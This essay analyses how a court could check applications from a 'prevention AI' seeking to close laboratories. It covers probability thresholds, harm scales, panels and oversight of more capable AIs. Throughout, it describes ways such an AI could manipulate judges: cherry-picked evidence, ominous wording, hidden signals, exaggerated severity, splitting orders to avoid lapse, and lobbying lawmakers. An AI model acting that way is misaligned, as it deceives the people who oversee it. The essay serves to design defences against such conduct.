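Even with a cap on length, an AI can choose the two most alarming documents, describe them in ominous words and pick a flattering set of past cases. The cap might only reduce its persuasiveness to that of an excellent human advocate, which is still a problem when nobody argues the other side.

If a developer trained the AI on panel rulings, it would also learn which entries help an application succeed. If panels rarely refuse when the contrary evidence concerns paperwork, for example, the AI might start to disclose paperwork problems ahead of more serious ones. Changing the form from time to time would disrupt such habits, but judges would have to keep learning new layouts and could no longer easily compare old and new applications.

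A stronger measure would stop the panel from reading the AI's prose at all. Court staff, or a separate AI, could restate the observations in plain, standard language and remove the argument. This would block emotive wording and might also disrupt any hidden signal to the liberty advocate. The AI would still choose which facts to present, and only an independent look at the underlying records can test that choice. The restatement could also lose an important distinction, such as the one between a machine that *can* spread a pathogen and one that somebody has altered to do so. Both the AI and the advocate should therefore see the restated version before the panel does and be able to object to any change in meaning.

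## How should a court rule when it cannot fully check the AI's case?

If doubts remain after every available check, the panel will usually do best with a small, short order that lapses unless the AI brings new evidence. The panel also needs a fixed scale for how bad each kind of threat would be. Otherwise, the AI could win an order by exaggerating the harm, without evidence that the threat is real.

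### Where the 25% comes from

Let *C* be the cost of an order, *H* the harm it would avert if the threat is real, and *p* the threat probability. Granting the order costs *C* either way. Refusing it costs *p* × *H* on average. The panel should therefore grant when:

*p* > *C* / *H*

If an order does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 4 units if the threat is real, the threshold is a 25% chance that the threat is real. At exactly 25%, granting the order and refusing it are equally good. This fits the panel's view that missing a threat is three times as bad as issuing an unwarranted order. Even a justified order does 1 unit of harm, so missing a real threat is only 3 units worse than stopping it, while an unwarranted order is 1 unit worse than no order.

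Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather forecaster, cites versions of it from 1952 and 1977. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to checking AI answers. If an answer has a 30% chance of containing a fault, a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 30% of the loss it would prevent.

The threshold for preventive action is easy to calculate once the harms of acting needlessly and failing to act have been weighed, but people disagree widely about those harms. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, calculates probability thresholds for detaining people to prevent violence. Three days' detention to prevent a murder might require only 9%, while two years' detention to prevent an assault that causes little injury might require 91%. In a study of restraints in psychiatric hospitals, the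 typical former patient considered one needless restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone dangerous, while the typical doctor considered one such failure as bad as seven needless restraints. By the same formula, the patients' threshold would be about 99% and the doctors' 12.5%. Judges asked about short-term commitment to hospital gave thresholds from 1% to 56%.

If each panel chose its own weights, the ruling would depend heavily on who was sitting. A legislature could set them instead, as some of the scholars Jellema cites prefer. Jellema suggests stating the weights openly, calculating the threshold they produce, and revising them if it seems unreasonable. The article's first attempt gives 10%, which Jellema rejects as far too low, and the second gives about 50%. This is a sensible way to write a law, but a panel deciding an application should not use it, because it could adjust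 the weights until they supported the ruling it already wanted.

### When the AI claims a bigger disaster

If the AI says that the harm would be ten times as great, the threshold falls from 25% to 2.5%. Since 10% of past referrals were real threats, every application then passes before the AI has presented any evidence about the laboratory.

In *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), someone with no forecast should either always act or never act, whichever leads to the smaller loss. Suppose a panel hears 100 cases, 10 of which involve real threats. Each order causes a loss of 1, and the AI claims that each threat left unaddressed causes a loss of 40. If the AI is right, the panel should grant every order, for a total loss of 100, because refusing them all would lose 400. But if each threat really causes a loss of only 4, refusing them all would lose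 40. A panel that believed the false claim would issue 90 unwarranted orders and lose 60 more than one that never acted.

The precautionary principle, which favours caution when the danger is uncertain, can have the same effect. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) show that it calls for preventive action exactly when the possible losses are so unequal that the decision-maker should act regardless of the evidence.

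*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends taking small chances of huge disasters seriously. It considers the objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that someone could then get almost anything prohibited by claiming that it risks a big enough disaster. The paper replies in part that people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. A court can't rely on that reply, because the prevention AI supplies both the probability and the size of the disaster.

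The AI should therefore have to prove the severity separately, because an average doesn't show which outcomes the harm comes from. For example, a 90% chance of a harm of 4 and a 10% chance of a harm of 364 average 40, but the unlikely worst case accounts for 91% of that. The panel should ask for evidence for that worst case specifically.

Better still, the legislature could assign a harm figure to each class of threat, and the AI would have to prove which class the case belongs to. Outside scientists can test, for example, whether a microbe spreads between people. A fixed figure could be too low for a new kind of threat, though, and experts sometimes underestimate severity. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a 1954 nuclear test that produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8 because the designers had neglected one of the reactions. If the panel's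 harm figure were too low by the same factor, the right threshold would be between about 7% and 13%, not 25%.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues also point out that a risk calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance is:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million. An error rate that high is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. One safety argument for a particle collider contained a flaw that nobody noticed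 until the machine had been running for five years.

This correction matters most for very small probabilities, and Ord and colleagues say that it hardly changes moderate ones. But a prevention AI's argument could be wrong much more often than a published paper, and its applications may sit right on the threshold. If there is a 20% chance that the argument behind a 25% estimate is flawed, and the figure would then fall back to 10%:

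0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 10% = 22%

The panel should refuse. A 90% estimate with the same chance of a flaw falls only to 74%, well above the threshold. The same reasoning applies to a liberty advocate who argues that an attack is impossible, since that argument may also be flawed.

The panel could build in a margin by requiring confidence in the probability itself. Jellema describes a proposal to require 90% confidence that a person's risk of reoffending exceeds 50%. With one real risk-assessment tool, that meant a predicted risk of at least 65%. If the panel in the laboratory cases required a probability of 35% instead of 25%, the AI could win at most about 29 orders in 100 cases instead of 40. The unwarranted orders would fall from 30 to about 19, provided the AI responded by investigating more thoroughly. If the AI had no better test, the margin would only make the panel refuse more orders against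 real threats. One critic calls such two-level standards a "sleight of hand", because 90% confidence sounds demanding even when the risk itself is low.

When the panel can't estimate the chance of a flaw in the argument, it can still look at who made the argument and how. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, considers how a court could judge a claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a planet-destroying black hole. Nearly every expert had some connection to the project, and all five members of the project's safety group came from the theory division of CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider. Johnson recommends asking what the experts stand to gain and how many judgement calls the argument needs, since a longer argument leaves more room for bias. A court can also compare what experts say about their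 own project with what they say about similar risks elsewhere. A panel could similarly test a prevention AI by showing it equivalent evidence in a case where an order would not serve its goal. The AI might recognise the test, but a large difference between its two answers would be a good reason for doubt.

### Liberties that are not for sale

Everything so far assumes that enough expected harm can justify any restriction. Many people reject that for at least some liberties. European human rights law, for example, forbids states from deporting anyone who would face a real risk of torture, however dangerous that person is. Governments have asked the European Court of Human Rights to weigh the risk of torture against the danger to the public, or to demand stronger proof of that risk when the person is dangerous. The court has refused to do either.

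Under such a rule, the court must still decide whether the risk of torture is real, but it ignores how much good the deportation might do. Suppose a similar rule forbade closing any laboratory without evidence against that laboratory in particular. The AI's evidence concerns a machine that went to one of 40 laboratories, and nobody knows which. The panel would refuse the order whether the threat probability was 25% or 60%, even if the claimed harm were ten times greater. It could still approve measures that the rule doesn't cover, such as making the purchasing service trace the machine.

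This makes the panel much harder to steer, since the AI can no longer win by exaggerating the two numbers that are hardest to check. But some attacks will succeed that an order would have stopped. That risk is easier to accept when the measure is torture or indefinite detention than when it is closing a laboratory for a week, so the panel would probably still have to weigh the benefits and harms of most measures a prevention AI requests.

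Absolute rules can also favor granting an application. Johnson quotes a 1946 decision in which a US appeals court overturned a refusal to stop coal mining that might undermine a railway. The appeals court wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would require a panel to grant every application that mentioned a possible death.

### Missing evidence, panels and compensation

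An adverse inference is an assumption that missing evidence would have hurt the side that should have produced it. It applies the scepticism about silence that a rational judge would have in economic theory. In the earlier example, the AI left project records unread or unreported in 80 of 100 suspicious cases, and 20 of those 80 were real threats. A panel that drew the inference every time would refuse all 80 orders, avoiding 60 unwarranted ones but missing 20 threats. If missing one threat is as bad as issuing three unwarranted orders, refusing all 80 is no better than granting them all.

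The benefit comes later, if the AI learns that it must read the records. It would then win 40 orders, all justified. So the inference penalizes poor investigation, but the panel learns little from it about the case at hand. The panel should use it only if the AI could have obtained the evidence in time without warning anyone. Otherwise the public would bear the penalty, facing real attacks because the AI could not obtain some records.

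Several judges can be better than one, if their mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose each judge would grant 90% of justified applications and 30% of unwarranted ones, and the AI files 10 justified and 30 unwarranted applications:

| Who decides | Threats missed | Unwarranted orders | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Two out of three | 0.3 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
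| All three must agree | 2.7 | 0.8 | 8.9 |

Requiring unanimity protects liberty best but misses more than a quarter of the threats. Real judges would gain less than this from voting, because they would all hear the same AI. Weighting votes by confidence worked best among the group methods that Carro and colleagues tested with human judges. When panels of similar judges deliberated, minorities that started with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A court might therefore choose panel members with different backgrounds, such as a judge, a biologist and someone who has run a laboratory.

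Review after the order ends would let the court compensate people who lost money. Compensation would only shift the loss to someone else, and it would not replace a ruined experiment or the patients' lost time, so it should not lower the threshold for granting an order. A panel might still grant orders more freely if it knew that the laboratories would get their money back. Charging the payments to the AI's operator could prevent that by giving the operator a reason to screen out weak applications. The court shouldn't make owners prove that they were harmless, which may be impossible. It could compensate every laboratory that investigators hadn't shown to be dangerous, which here means at least 39 of the 40.

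### Ruling on the 40 laboratories

On the AI's form, the chance of a release was 25% if the panel refused, 9% with a week of inspections and 5% with a 90-day suspension. The suspension would prevent four fifths of real attacks. If that averts a harm of 4, the full harm of an attack is 5. Suppose a week of inspections costs a tenth as much as the suspension:

| Measure | Average harm averted | Cost | Net benefit |
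|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One week of inspections | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Suspend for 90 days | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Some of the scholars Jellema discusses would apply a least-restrictive-measure rule to preventive detention. Under that rule, the panel would choose the inspections. This result doesn't depend much on the AI's 9% figure, because inspections remain the better choice unless they would leave the chance of a release above 23%.

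The AI's best argument against inspections was that the first visits could warn the attacker. If the panel accepts this, it must choose between closing the laboratories and doing nothing. It could close them for seven days while an official asks the public grant agency whether any of the nine laboratories with vaccine grants had budgeted for the machine. Suppose the official would find such a budget entry in 60% of harmless cases but only 10% of real plots. If the official finds one, the probability of a real plot falls from 25% to about 5%, and the order lapses. If not, the probability rises to about 43%, and the panel can extend the closure.

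If a real attack is equally likely on any of the 90 days, closing the laboratories for the first week has a net benefit of about zero. The whole plan has a net benefit of about 0.35, because the panel keeps them closed for the other 83 days only if the evidence has become stronger. Closing them for all 90 days, or refusing outright, has a net benefit of zero.

Short orders work only if there is a real chance they will lapse. The FBI renewed its surveillance of Carter Page three times while the evidence for it was getting weaker. An AI could similarly split one 90-day order into 13 weekly ones, each of which looks minor. Each renewal should require evidence that the panel has not seen before, and the court should limit the total number of days.

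### Refusing an order that was needed

It would also be a mistake for a panel to distrust everything the AI says. The law professor Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) explains that a stricter standard of proof shifts errors from wrongly acting to wrongly failing to act. Suppose an honest AI brings 10 applications, each with a threat probability of 40%, and a suspicious panel halves every figure to 20% and refuses them all. On average, this avoids six unwarranted orders but lets four attacks through, for a net loss of 6.

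Halving the AI's figures also penalizes honest estimates, because an AI that puts a probability at 40% would have to say 80% to make the panel believe 40%. Even an AI that wanted accurate rulings would therefore learn to exaggerate. If there are enough past cases to measure the AI's accuracy, a correction based on that record is much better than a general discount.

In the long run, courts may be more likely to become too trusting. The public sees an attack that a court failed to prevent, but cannot easily tell a needless closure from one that prevented an attack. Judges who worry about blame would therefore tend to grant more orders, especially after an attack. This is one reason to fix the threshold and the harm figures during calm periods, and to publish how many orders turned out to have no plot behind them.

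### If the AI is far more capable than the court

All these rules work only if the panel can follow the evidence well enough to apply them. A much more capable AI might work out what persuades each judge, anticipate every check and make arguments in which no human could find a flaw.

A good procedure may make up for the difference in ability between the court and the AI. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes such a procedure mathematically. A person checks parts of an AI's claim one at a time, rejects the claim at the first failure, and accepts it only after enough checks have passed. If time runs out, the person rejects it. As long as each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, the chance of ever accepting one stays below a chosen limit, however clever the AI is.

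The paper's example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no clashes. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a bad schedule has at least a 1% chance of failing each time. An organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly needs more than 300 passes to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. But if 1% of checks wrongly failed a good schedule, it would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. A court that adopted this method could reject nearly all true warnings to exclude false ones.

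The method also needs claims with definite answers and checks that people can carry out. A court could use it to check whether the AI opened all 1,200 purchase records, but not whether there is a 25% chance of a release or how many people would die. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people, and they warn that an AI could still present an accurate answer in a way that makes it harder for a person to check.

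The pessimistic view is that an AI with a large enough advantage will win any winnable hearing. There is some evidence for this. Engels and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Elasky and colleagues, compared methods of overseeing AI in four games. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but every method worked less well as the overseen AI became stronger.

Zhang and colleagues' simulations of a looser version of their method, with a weaker AI as the checker, suggest that the difficulty of the question also matters. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 6–9% of them. On a harder exam, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones, so Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was right. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked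 GPT-5.5's first answers on the same exam, it accepted 37% of the wrong ones and 74% of the right ones, so a more capable checker could still tell them apart.

No experiment has tested human judges against an AI as far beyond them in ability as the pessimists imagine. As AIs become more capable, court procedures would most likely still work for checking narrow facts, such as which records the AI opened, after they had stopped working for estimating the overall probability of the threat. A court could respond by making its ruling depend less on that probability.

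A court could give its judges an AI of their own. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a warden, a third-party AI that watches a conversation and privately advises the person whom another AI is trying to persuade. The warden can't block the other AI's messages, and the person can ignore its advice. It might expose manipulation that a judge would miss, but the judge would then have to trust the warden, which could share the prevention AI's blind spots.

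Having one AI investigate and another apply to the court would address an earlier stage of the problem. The investigator would be rewarded for accuracy and, like the court's own investigator, would share its findings with both sides. Since it would gain nothing from an order, it would have no reason to stop looking just when the evidence reached 25%. The separation could fail if both AIs came from the same model, or if the investigator had also learned to value preventing mass death over accuracy. The applicant could also steer the investigation by choosing which suspicions to send to the investigator.

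The strongest protection against persuasion is a law that bars a prevention AI from requesting certain measures, such as detaining a person or destroying a laboratory's samples, and bars the panel from granting them. Even a perfect argument could not then obtain them at the hearing. If one of those measures were the only way to stop an attack, human officials would have to seek it under ordinary law, perhaps too late. The case for such a ban is strongest where a mistake would be severe and irreversible. For a week's closure, a fallible hearing is probably better than a ban, because the panel can end the closure and the state can pay compensation.

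The AI might still get around a ban by renaming the measure, so the law should define banned measures by their effect on people. The AI might also try to persuade the legislature to change the law, most likely just after an attack. A long waiting period before any change took effect would give people time to hear from someone other than the AI.
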